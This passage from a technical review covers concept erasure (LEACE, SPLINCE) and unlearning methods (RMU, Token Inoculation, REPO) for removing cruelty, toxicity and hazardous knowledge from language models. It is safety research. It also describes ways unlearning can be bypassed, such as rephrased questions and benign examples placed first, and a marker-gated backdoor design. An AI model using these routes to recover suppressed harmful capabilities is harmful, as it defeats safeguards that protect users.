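LEACE first subtracts the average activation μ. The matrix W then whitens the result, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. P keeps only the part that lies along the whitened covariance with the concept. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation. For a concept with two classes, such as cruel and harmless, P projects onto a line, so LEACE removes one dimension out of thousands.

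"Smallest change" means the smallest average squared distance between the activations before and after the edit, among all affine edits that achieve linear guardedness. (An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant.) With two classes, there is a simple way to see how LEACE finds this minimum. Write g for the covariance between the activations and the label. LEACE moves each activation only along g:

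$$r(x) = x - g\,\big(a\cdot(x-\mu)\big), \qquad a\cdot g = 1$$

The condition a·g = 1 makes the class averages coincide. Many choices of a satisfy it, and LEACE uses the one for which the subtracted amount varies least. Every choice moves activations along the same line, so the one LEACE uses gives the smallest change under a whole family of distance measures, including those that weight changes to some of an activation's numbers more heavily than others.

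Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an earlier method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to find the concept, removes the direction it used, and repeats until no classifier succeeds. RLACE, from 2022, trains a projection and a linear classifier against each other so that the projection hides the concept from the classifier. The *LEACE* paper compares INLP and LEACE at removing 18 part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. RLACE came close to LEACE in a test on gender, but took about a hundred times as long.

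### How much of a neighbouring concept is lost

The smallest possible edit can still remove something useful, because the formula doesn't include how the model uses the activations. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that whitened activations have only two dimensions. Researchers have rated texts for how cruel they are and for how much they describe an injury, and have scaled both ratings to have a variance of 1. The covariances with the activations are

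$$v_{\text{cruel}} = (0.4,\ 0), \qquad v_{\text{injury}} = (0.3,\ 0.4)$$

R², a standard measure of linear predictability, is the share of a rating's variation that the best linear predictor explains. With these scalings, R² is the squared length of the covariance vector. It is 0.4² = 0.16 for cruelty and 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 for injury.

LEACE removes the first dimension, the only one that carries linear information about cruelty. The injury vector becomes (0, 0.4), and a linear predictor's R² for injury falls from 0.25 to 0.16, an unintended loss of 36%.

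The general rule follows from the geometry. Let θ be the angle between the two vectors. The part of the injury vector that lies along the cruelty vector has length |v_injury| cos θ, and this is the part that LEACE removes. The share of R² lost is therefore

$$\frac{|v_{\text{injury}}|^2\cos^2\theta}{|v_{\text{injury}}|^2} = \cos^2\theta = \left(\frac{v_{\text{cruel}}\cdot v_{\text{injury}}}{|v_{\text{cruel}}|\,|v_{\text{injury}}|}\right)^2$$

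In the example, cos θ = 0.12 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6, and its square is 0.36. Erasing one concept removes none of the other if the two are at right angles, and all of it if they lie on the same line.

The length of the cruelty vector cancels out of the formula, so erasing even a faint trace of cruelty, with a vector of (0.04, 0), would remove just as much of the injury concept. Removing a weak concept can therefore damage other concepts as much as removing a strong one.

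The cosine is also the correlation between the best linear prediction of cruelty and the best linear prediction of injury, so it depends on the labelled texts. If all the cruel examples describe beatings, the measured cruelty direction will be closer to the injury direction, and LEACE will remove more of the injury concept. Adding examples of cruelty without injury, such as humiliation or blackmail, should make the direction more specific to cruelty.

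Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use this squared cosine to measure how much two concepts overlap. They also measure the damage directly by erasing one concept with LEACE, refitting a predictor for the other and recording how much worse it performs. Their method transforms the representation to separate the unwanted concept from the task, then applies an existing eraser. Across several datasets and erasers, this raised accuracy on the worst-affected group by about 22 points on average, while leaving a similar amount of the unwanted concept readable. Entanglement between a concept and its neighbours can therefore be partly reduced, at least when both are labelled.

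### Readers that are not linear

Two classes can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose every harmless text has the value 0 in some dimension, while half the cruel texts have the value 1 and the other half −1. Both classes average 0, so no linear predictor can separate them, but a predictor that squares the value can do so perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows how large this gap can be. The researchers applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity face photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling. They did this for 85 pairs of attributes. They then trained classifiers to recover the erased attribute and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance.

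On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored between 0.54 and 0.55, because averages that match in one sample match only approximately in another. A small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90, so almost all the information was still there in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

These were image models, but the same weakness matters in language models because each layer contains nonlinear steps. Even if no linear predictor can find cruelty in a layer's input, those steps can make it linearly predictable in the output. *LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* expresses the hope that linear erasure will often be enough, since networks seem to store many features as directions. It also warns that a model trained while linear erasure is applied might learn to encode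 the concept nonlinearly.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

Concept scrubbing, a procedure from the *LEACE* paper, addresses this problem by applying LEACE at every layer. It works through the layers in order, fitting each eraser to the activations produced after the earlier erasers have been applied. Fitting all the erasers to the original model would not work reliably, because each edit changes the activations in later layers.

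The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens and tested the models on another 4 million. The results below cover four of the models and are in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Each extra bit halves the probability that the model typically gives to the next byte.

| Model | Untouched | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
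|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE made prediction so much worse that Pythia 12B did worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the number of lost dimensions does not explain the damage.

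Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), an earlier method, also achieves linear guardedness but does not adjust for correlations between the numbers in an activation. It did much more damage than LEACE in every model. Since both methods meet the same standard of erasure at each layer, at least some of SAL's damage must come from the loss of other useful features. The experiment can't show how much of LEACE's damage has the same cause, because the models rely on grammar and losing it should also make them worse at prediction.

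Part of speech is also an extreme choice of concept, because every word has one. A model needs information about cruelty for far fewer predictions, so scrubbing it would probably harm the model's predictions less on average. The *LEACE* paper calls for tests that scrub narrower concepts and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

Such measurements are necessary because linear guardedness describes what someone can read from the activations, and a concept can be easy to read without having much influence on the output. In BERT, linear classifiers identify parts of speech best from the earlier layers. But erasing parts of speech from one layer at a time changed BERT's predictions only mildly up to layer 8 and harmed them most at layer 11. A guarantee that cruelty can't be read linearly from the activations therefore doesn't directly show whether a model will write something cruel. Experiments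 that steer or remove an "evil" direction in a chat model test that more directly.

### Concepts that reappear within subgroups

The *LEACE* paper also reports a test on short biographies of people in 28 professions. Erasing gender from BERT's last layer lowered a classifier's accuracy at naming the profession from 79.3% to 77.3%. The test measured gender bias as the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier named their profession correctly. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations.

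LEACE makes the average activations for women and men equal across all the biographies, but the bias measure compares women and men in the same profession, where the averages can still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this conditional leakage and proves that some leakage must remain whenever the erased concept and the task are statistically associated and the activations still carry a linear signal for the task.

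Another invented example shows why. Suppose 80% of cruel texts describe an injury, compared with 20% of harmless texts. A linear score for injury averages 10 points higher on texts that describe one, for cruel and harmless texts alike. After LEACE, cruel and harmless texts must have the same average score overall. The averages in the four groups then have to look like this, apart from a constant:

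| | Harmless | Cruel |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 0 | −6 |
| Injury | 10 | 4 |
| Average over the whole class | 2 | 2 |

Within each row, a cruel text scores 6 points lower than a harmless one. Anyone who knows whether a text describes an injury can therefore use the score to guess whether it is cruel. If d is the gap in score between texts with and without an injury, and β is the share of injury texts among the cruel minus the share among the harmless, the gap within each row is

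$$m_{\text{cruel}} - m_{\text{harmless}} = -\beta d$$

With β = 0.6 and d = 10, this gives −6. The gap disappears only if β is zero, which requires choosing texts in which cruelty and injury are unrelated, or if d is zero, which requires giving up the injury signal.

In the table, a text about a beating now scores 4, while one about a skiing accident scores 10, so the beating looks less like an injury in the model's activations. A detector that reads this score would tend to miss injuries that someone caused deliberately.

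The same pattern appeared in a test on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether the image showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The scores are AUROC values for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays.

| What the classifier detects | Untouched | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
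|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear or nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the performance of the linear diagnosis by 0.176, and the tube was still detectable. Treated cases became harder to diagnose than untreated ones, as in the invented example.

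*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes a remedy called TC-LEACE, which makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of across all images. It cut the loss to 0.042 with about the same leakage. But it leaves any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis, so it gives up LEACE's overall guarantee. On the photographs of faces, it did better only for strongly associated attributes, and the main planned test across all 85 pairs did not confirm an advantage. All this evidence comes from images. The proof also applies to the activations of a language model, but it does not establish how large the effect would be there.

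### Keeping one chosen task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed a version of LEACE that protects one chosen task. Later papers call it SPLINCE, though an early version of the paper has SPLICE. Let Σ_xz be the covariance between the activations and the concept, and Σ_xy the covariance with the task. SPLINCE looks for the matrix P that changes the activations least while meeting two conditions:

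$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

LEACE requires only that the edited activations have zero covariance with the erased concept. This can remove information a task needs when the task and the concept are closely related. In a set of biographies where 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors, erasing gender with LEACE left only 7% of the squared covariance between the activations and being a professor. SPLINCE also erases the concept, but it keeps all of this covariance by design.

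A method can keep the covariance and still lose information, as the two-dimensional example shows. LEACE turns an activation (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). If the task is to recognise injuries, SPLINCE turns it into (0.75x₂, x₂). This restores the injury vector to (0.3, 0.4), but the first number is now a multiple of the second, so it adds no information. A refitted predictor still has an R² of 0.16, the same as after LEACE. SPLINCE also changes the activations more, with an average squared change of 1.56, compared with 1 for LEACE.

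Holstege and colleagues prove that whenever two erasers discard the same directions, a linear predictor retrained without a penalty on large weights will make identical predictions after either one. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the predictor is retrained with such a penalty or not retrained at all. The second case is usual for language models, whose later layers are not retrained after the erasure.

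To test SPLINCE on language models, Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for how strongly people stereotype it as male, and another for how strongly the word itself indicates a man, as "waiter" does and "waitress" does not. The aim was to erase the stereotype while keeping the information about gender that the word itself carries. The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he", so a value of 1 means no effect.

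| Model | Eraser | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both erasers removed most of the effect of stereotypes at the last layer. LEACE also weakened the effect of facts, by more than half in Llama 3 8B. SPLINCE did better on this measure, but it made both Llama 2 models rely on facts considerably more than before. When Holstege and colleagues applied it to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the measured effect of facts rose to 78.17, almost five times the original.

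SPLINCE protects only tasks that someone has labelled, and it may distort everything else more than LEACE does. A developer who erases the concept of cruelty while protecting the model's ability to recognise injuries could still damage its ability to recognise grief. SPLINCE may also work less well when it has to protect many things at once. When Holstege and colleagues tested whether a model could work out which of two people a pronoun referred to, SPLINCE did worse as they applied it to more layers. They suggest this may be because the protected task had a large number of possible answers (40).

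SPLINCE also can't protect a task whose covariance points in the same direction as the concept's. It therefore can't erase cruelty and keep a linear detector of cruelty, because the concept and the task would be the same. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that, because SPLINCE keeps the task's linear signal, conditional leakage must remain whenever the task and the concept are associated.

### The cost of hiding a concept from every reader

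A stricter goal is to leave no information about the concept for any predictor, linear or not. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a ceiling on how much else can survive. It measures information in bits, using entropy H, which is the number of bits needed on average to identify a value. If X′ is the edited activation and shares no information with the concept Z, then the information I that it shares with the original X satisfies

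$$I(X';X) \le H(X \mid Z)$$

The right side is the uncertainty that remains about an activation once the concept is known. The result assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that none occurs in both classes. Under these assumptions, the right side equals H(X) − H(Z), so perfect erasure must remove at least H(Z), the information in the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, that is at most one bit.

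In a simple case, an eraser can remove a concept while losing little information. If there are 1,024 equally likely activations, half of them from cruel texts, identifying one takes 10 bits. An eraser could pair each cruel activation with a harmless one and output only the pair's number. That number doesn't reveal whether the text was cruel, but it keeps 9 of the 10 bits.

But a count of bits doesn't measure how useful the preserved information is. The eraser might pair a threat about money with a fair warning about money, or with a cake recipe. Both pairings preserve 9 bits, but with the second you can't tell whether the text was about money or baking. *Fundamental Limits* also notes that some data can't reach the ceiling, and that finding the best matching between two groups is computationally hard in general, though a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the best one.

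Practical nonlinear erasers have weaker guarantees. Kernel methods transform the activations with a fixed nonlinear function and then apply linear erasure. According to *LEACE*, they protect poorly against readers that use a different function. Other methods train a neural network to do the erasing. According to *Fundamental Limits*, these show promise in tests but often remove a lot of other information, and they don't guarantee that they erase the concept completely or keep as much of the rest as possible. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated.

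Even after perfect erasure, a concept can reappear within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* illustrates this with two independent yes-or-no facts, each with a 50% chance of being true, and an edited activation that records only whether they differ. The activation alone reveals nothing about either fact, but anyone who also knows one fact can work out the other.

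## Can a model lose the harmful use of a concept and keep the benign use?

Current unlearning methods are only partly able to remove a concept's harmful uses and keep its benign ones. Encryption, for example, is a dual-use concept because it protects bank customers and also hides criminals' messages. On the one benchmark built to test whether the two kinds of use can be separated, training a model to refuse harmful requests worked better than any unlearning method, though refusal leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

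Most benchmarks can't show whether a model can lose the harmful use of a concept and keep the benign one, because their forget and retain sets have little in common. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that this makes unlearning look more successful than it is. The survey's example of a concept with both uses is Botox, which treats migraine but is also relevant to bioweapons.

### How ConceptGuard pairs the two uses

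Kale and Harris built ConceptGuard from 2,583 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text uses a concept harmfully and the other uses the same concept benignly. The pairs cover 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering (219) and disinformation (103).

The dataset starts from a public collection of harmful prompts and the unsafe answers that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave to them. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with a concept, and two annotators checked a sample of the labels and merged rare concepts into broader ones. For each harmful answer, GPT-5 wrote a benign question about the same concept, with an answer of similar length and structure. The harmful answers form the forget set, and the benign answers the retain set.

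Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access. Suppose one user asks for a phone script in which the caller pretends to be from the IT department and gets an employee to reveal a password, and another asks for a lesson that teaches staff to recognise such calls. The first request is harmful and the second is benign, but both require knowing that the caller claims authority, invents an emergency and discourages the employee from checking. A model that had forgotten all this could not write the lesson.

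To score a model, GPT-5.4 rates its answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and its answers to benign questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Contextual separation is the difference:

$$\text{Sep}(c) = \text{Help}_c - \text{Harm}_c, \qquad \text{CtxtSep} = \sum_{c} w_c\,\text{Sep}(c)$$

Here c is a concept and w_c is its share of all questions. A model that refuses to write the phone script (harm 0.1) but writes a decent lesson (help 0.7) has a separation of 0.6. A model that does both jobs equally well has a separation of 0, and so does a model that answers both requests with gibberish. The separation score therefore needs to be reported with the harm and help scores.

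Every concept has as many harmful questions as benign ones, so the overall score equals average helpfulness minus average harmfulness. Pairing the harmful questions with benign questions about other concepts would not change it. Only the scores for single concepts show whether a model can tell harmful uses of a concept such as encryption from benign ones.

### What four unlearning methods achieved

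Kale and Harris tested Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models. They fine-tuned each model on both halves of every pair, then tried to remove the harmful half while continuing to train on the benign half. They used gradient ascent, RMU, SimNPO, and UNDIAL. SimNPO directly lowers the probability of the harmful answers. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a version of its own predictions in which the words it should forget are less likely.

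For comparison, they trained one model on the benign half alone and another on the benign half plus short refusals of all the harmful prompts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
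| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Benign half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful use mostly by removing both uses. It made the model less helpful than the untouched one, even though it also trained on the benign answers. The damage was worse in the smallest Qwen model, where helpfulness was 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the untouched model.

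RMU did best of the four methods, but its model was still more than twice as harmful as the untouched model. Its separation was higher only because its benign answers were better, probably because it had been trained on thousands of benign answers from GPT-5.

The same is true across the Qwen models:

| Qwen 2.5 | Separation, untouched | Separation, RMU | Harmfulness, untouched | Harmfulness, RMU |
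|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 7B | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 32B | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

RMU's separation grew with model size, but growth in the untouched models' separation accounts for more than half of that increase. SimNPO's separation stayed at 0.41 from 7B to 32B.

The score of 0.62 shows what a model can achieve on this benchmark, but the model that earned it still had harmful knowledge. Although it never saw ConceptGuard's harmful texts, it started as an ordinary chat model that had learnt from the internet and already gave few harmful answers. The unlearning methods had a harder job because they had to undo ten passes of training on the harmful answers. The retain set was also as close to the forget set as possible, and RMU struggled with that arrangement in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

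Better settings might narrow the gap, since Kale and Harris did not tune the methods for each model. Their paper mentions three random seeds in one place and a single run per setting in another, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the gap between 0.31 and 0.62 is too large to dismiss as random variation.

### Which concepts separate well

Kale and Harris conclude that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. In the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts under all four methods, while robotics and surveillance were always among the three worst. In Llama, the three best were always encryption, social engineering and telecommunications, while automation was always among the three worst.

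The rankings differed between models. Automation was in the top three for three of the four methods in the small Qwen model but ranked near the bottom in Llama. Under RMU, encryption was in the top three in Llama and the bottom three in Qwen. A developer can't assume that if a concept's harmful and benign uses separate cleanly in one model, they will also do so in another.

The conclusion is right about the order of the concepts but not about the overall level of separation, which depended heavily on the method. In the largest Qwen model, separation ranged from 0.01 under gradient ascent to 0.53 under RMU. The order may be similar across methods because they were all applied to the same fine-tuned model, whose strengths and weaknesses carried over.

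### Shortcuts in the test

A model might pass ConceptGuard without learning anything about harm, because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones. An unlearning method could just suppress GPT-3.5's writing style. In the cybersecurity pair that Kale and Harris print, the harmful answer opens with "Sure, here's", while the benign one goes straight to advice about layers of defence.

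The test questions also resemble the training data, because GPT-5 wrote each one to draw out a particular training answer. Unlearning often looks more effective on such questions than it is. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that existing methods often fail when the same knowledge appears in a different form from the one in training. In Peleg and colleagues' experiment on the Challenger disaster, the RMU model still revealed every fact when asked reversed questions, such as "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"

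Both shortcuts should make separation easier than it would be in practice, so the low scores, if anything, overstate how well the methods work. The judging seems adequate. After Kale and Harris rewrote the judge's instructions, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The benign questions tend to be about defence and education, which leaves out the hardest cases. Someone who trains staff may want a realistic fake call for practice, and its text would be nearly identical to the harmful script. The model may have no way to check which purpose the user has.

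### Refusing the harmful use

Kale and Harris tried refusal training on two models, and in both it beat every unlearning method on ConceptGuard. But they trained the models to refuse the same prompts the test questions were based on, and they measured only what the models wrote, so the result does not show that the models lack the harmful capability.

Refusal did less well in a biology test. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 14B on open-ended versions of the WMDP biology questions and MMLU's virology questions. The last column counts answers in which at least one of three judge models found usable hazardous detail.

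| Model | Virology, correct | Virology, refused | Hazardous biology, refused | Hazardous biology, usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 34.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 45.0% |
| Refusal training | 21.7% | 48.2% | 94.7% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 13.8% |
| Token Inoculation | 29.5% | 30.1% | 87.9% | 6.9% |

The model given refusal training refused nearly half of the harmless virology questions. The model trained with RMU refused none of them but got most of them wrong. Their shares of correct answers differed by three percentage points, which is only five of the 166 questions, and each method was run only once. About one in seven of the RMU model's wrong answers to hazardous questions was still unsafe because it contained something usable.

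The two studies probably got different results on refusal because their benign training data differed. Kale and Harris trained their model on a matching benign prompt for every prompt it had to refuse. Lee and colleagues used general chat and simple science as their benign data, so nothing in it showed the model how to tell hazardous biology from ordinary virology.

Token Inoculation keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and ties its use to a special marker. During further pretraining, the method puts the marker in front of hazardous sentences. It then trains the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker, and when users typed it themselves, the model still refused in most cases.

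To find out why this makes refusal more precise, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct, from 30% to 100%. They measured the selectivity of refusal as

$$1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on benign questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

Refusal selectivity is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses hazardous and benign questions equally often. Over 24 runs, models that had kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54. This moderate correlation suggests that removing what a model knows about a harmful use can make it worse at recognising which requests to refuse. Keeping that knowledge is acceptable only if the weights stay private, which Lee and colleagues assume.

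### Shielding the benign use from the update

Another approach is to find out where the model processes benign uses and forbid unlearning from acting there. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, runs benign questions through a model and finds a small set of directions that capture 95% of the size of its activations, measured by their squares. If the columns of V are these directions, the matrix

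$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

removes them from any activation. Unlearning then changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW P. For an activation h that lies entirely within the benign directions, Ph = 0, so

$$(W + \Delta W P)\,h = Wh$$

and the layer's output stays the same. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the benign directions took up only about 8% of the dimensions, which left plenty of room for the update.

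Ronchetti used gradient ascent on passages about hacking, then tested the models on 519 ConceptGuard pairs not used in that training. The models had not been fine-tuned on the harmful answers beforehand. Each answer scored 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused, so these separation scores are not comparable with those of Kale and Harris.

| Model | Separation | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
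| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.77 → 0.96 | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 0.22 → 0.33 | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.01 → 0.00 | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Qwen3.5 reached almost perfect separation between harmful and benign use while keeping nearly all its measured knowledge of hacking. It refused more often, although it hadn't been trained to. Ronchetti suggests that making technical answers less likely pushes a model towards the refusals it already tends to give. That couldn't happen with SmolLM3, which almost never refused to begin with. Granite did lose hazardous knowledge, but its general knowledge also fell by 20 points. The method preserved almost all compliance with benign requests, but compliance doesn't show whether the answers were still correct.

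Protecting the benign use also left a way to recover the harmful one. In a separate test, the treated Qwen3.5 complied with 1.5% of harmful requests when asked directly, and 15.8% when a matching benign question and answer came first. A version trained without the shield complied with none after the benign example, probably because the training had damaged its ability to use that example.

Harmful context can also disrupt benign answers, as the virus name did when Dang and colleagues added it to MMLU questions. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put a whole WMDP question before each MMLU question, and an RMU model's score fell from 56.4% to 29.4%.

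Ling and colleagues attribute the drop to where RMU sends the activations. Their method pulls activations on forget texts towards a weighted average of similar activations from retain texts, which the later layers can still process. With this method, the MMLU score fell from 56.6% to 43.0% in the same test, about half the drop seen with RMU. Real requests may be harder than those in *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that places questions about material to forget and material to keep one after another, because people often mix the two within a sentence.

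### Concepts with no benign twin

Kale and Harris left inherently malicious concepts, such as bioterrorism, out of ConceptGuard because the benchmark needs a benign use for every harmful use. Cruelty fits this scheme badly. People can use encryption well or badly, but the benign counterpart of a cruel message is usually a text about cruelty, such as a scene in a novel or advice to a victim. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence on whether a method could remove cruelty while preserving such texts.

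Social engineering is probably the closest concept it does cover, since it also works by putting pressure on people. Social engineering was among the three best-separated concepts under every method in Llama, but under none in the smallest Qwen model.

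## How precisely can cruelty, threats and toxicity be removed?

Several methods make language models much less toxic with little measured loss of general ability, but the evidence does not show that any of them can remove cruelty or threats without affecting anything else. Experiments that specifically target cruelty, sadism or threat-making are hard to find and may not exist. The closest ones target toxic language, harmful answers in general, or a character trait such as "evil".

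All of these differ importantly from cruelty. Toxicity tests score how offensive a text would seem, so they can miss a polite threat such as an extortionist's "it would be a shame if your customers heard about this." Studies of harmful answers mostly use instructions for crimes. The "evil" trait comes closest, but researchers usually produce it by telling a model to act evil, so they suppress a role more than a disposition.

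### Why a method built for knowledge barely reduces toxicity

When Atil and colleagues applied their objective for hazardous knowledge to toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2 or 3%. A second objective that they designed for toxicity lowered it by 6 to 24%, depending on the model.

Their explanation is that models handle facts and toxicity differently. Earlier research suggests that a model retrieves a fact at a few identifiable places, such as the tokens that name the fact's subject, and in particular ranges of layers. RMU scrambles the activations at one layer, which can be enough to interrupt the retrieval. Toxicity, however, is spread over many layers. Atil and colleagues trained a linear classifier at several layers of Llama 3.1 8B to separate toxic from harmless text, then compared the directions the classifiers had learnt. Most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so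 the direction that marks toxicity in one layer often differs considerably from the direction in another.

Their toxicity objective therefore uses a separate direction for each layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i \in I}\big(M^{i}_{\text{updated}}(x)\cdot w^{i}\big)^2\right]$$

Here x is a toxic text, Mⁱ(x) is the activation of its last token at layer i, and wⁱ is the toxicity direction at that layer. The loss is zero when the activation is at right angles to the toxicity direction in every chosen layer. The main experiments used nine layers (three early, three middle and three late), with Wikitext as the retain set.

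To test the result, the researchers had the models continue text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that tends to draw out toxic language, and a classifier scored the continuations. They then multiplied the non-toxic share by the MMLU score, corrected for guessing:

| Model | Untouched | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Multi-layer objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
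| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

RMU's failure to reduce toxicity is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the same study RMU also barely removed hazardous knowledge from three of the four models. The exception was Mistral, where RMU clearly removed hazardous knowledge but did not usefully reduce toxicity. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from only one model.

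The layer experiments support the explanation more directly. When Atil and colleagues changed only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed near its original level. Groups of three or more layers did better on average, especially groups with middle and late layers, and the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number. The pattern varied between models. In Qwen, some late layers trained so poorly that their loss rose above 80.

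The toxicity direction is also spread across many of an activation's numbers, and no small group dominates, so an engineer can't expect to find a few "toxic neurons" and switch them off.

This objective is less thorough than the linear erasure in LEACE, which gives toxic and harmless texts the same average activation. Atil and colleagues push the toxic texts' scores towards zero, but harmless texts may score well below zero, so a classifier could still tell the two apart. That could be an advantage if the model needs to keep recognising abuse.

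### Making toxic and harmless continuations look alike

REPO (Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization) is designed to remove the difference between toxic and harmless text at the level of single tokens. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained with it on 24,576 openings from Wikipedia sentences, each paired with one harmless and one toxic continuation written by a model.

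A small second network, the discriminator, reads the language model's activation for each token and guesses whether the token came from a toxic continuation. It trains to guess well. The language model trains at the same time to make it guess badly, while keeping its predictions on the harmless continuations close to the original's:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$$

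The retain loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, and the second loss is the discriminator's error, which the language model is trained to increase. The discriminator takes the last layer's activations as input, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from those same activations. If the activations in the toxic continuation exactly matched those in the harmless one, the model would predict the same next words in both, so it could no longer continue in a toxic way.

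DPO trains on the same kind of pairs but directly changes the probabilities of the two continuations. Circuit Breakers, another method in the comparison, pushes the activations on harmful texts to be perpendicular to their original directions. The toxicity column gives the average estimated probability that a reader would find the model's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts toxic.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, toxicity | Gemma 2B, toxicity | Gemma 2B, MMLU |
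|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.513 | 0.486 | 41.8% |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.215 | 42.2% |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 | 42.2% |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.439 | 42.3% |
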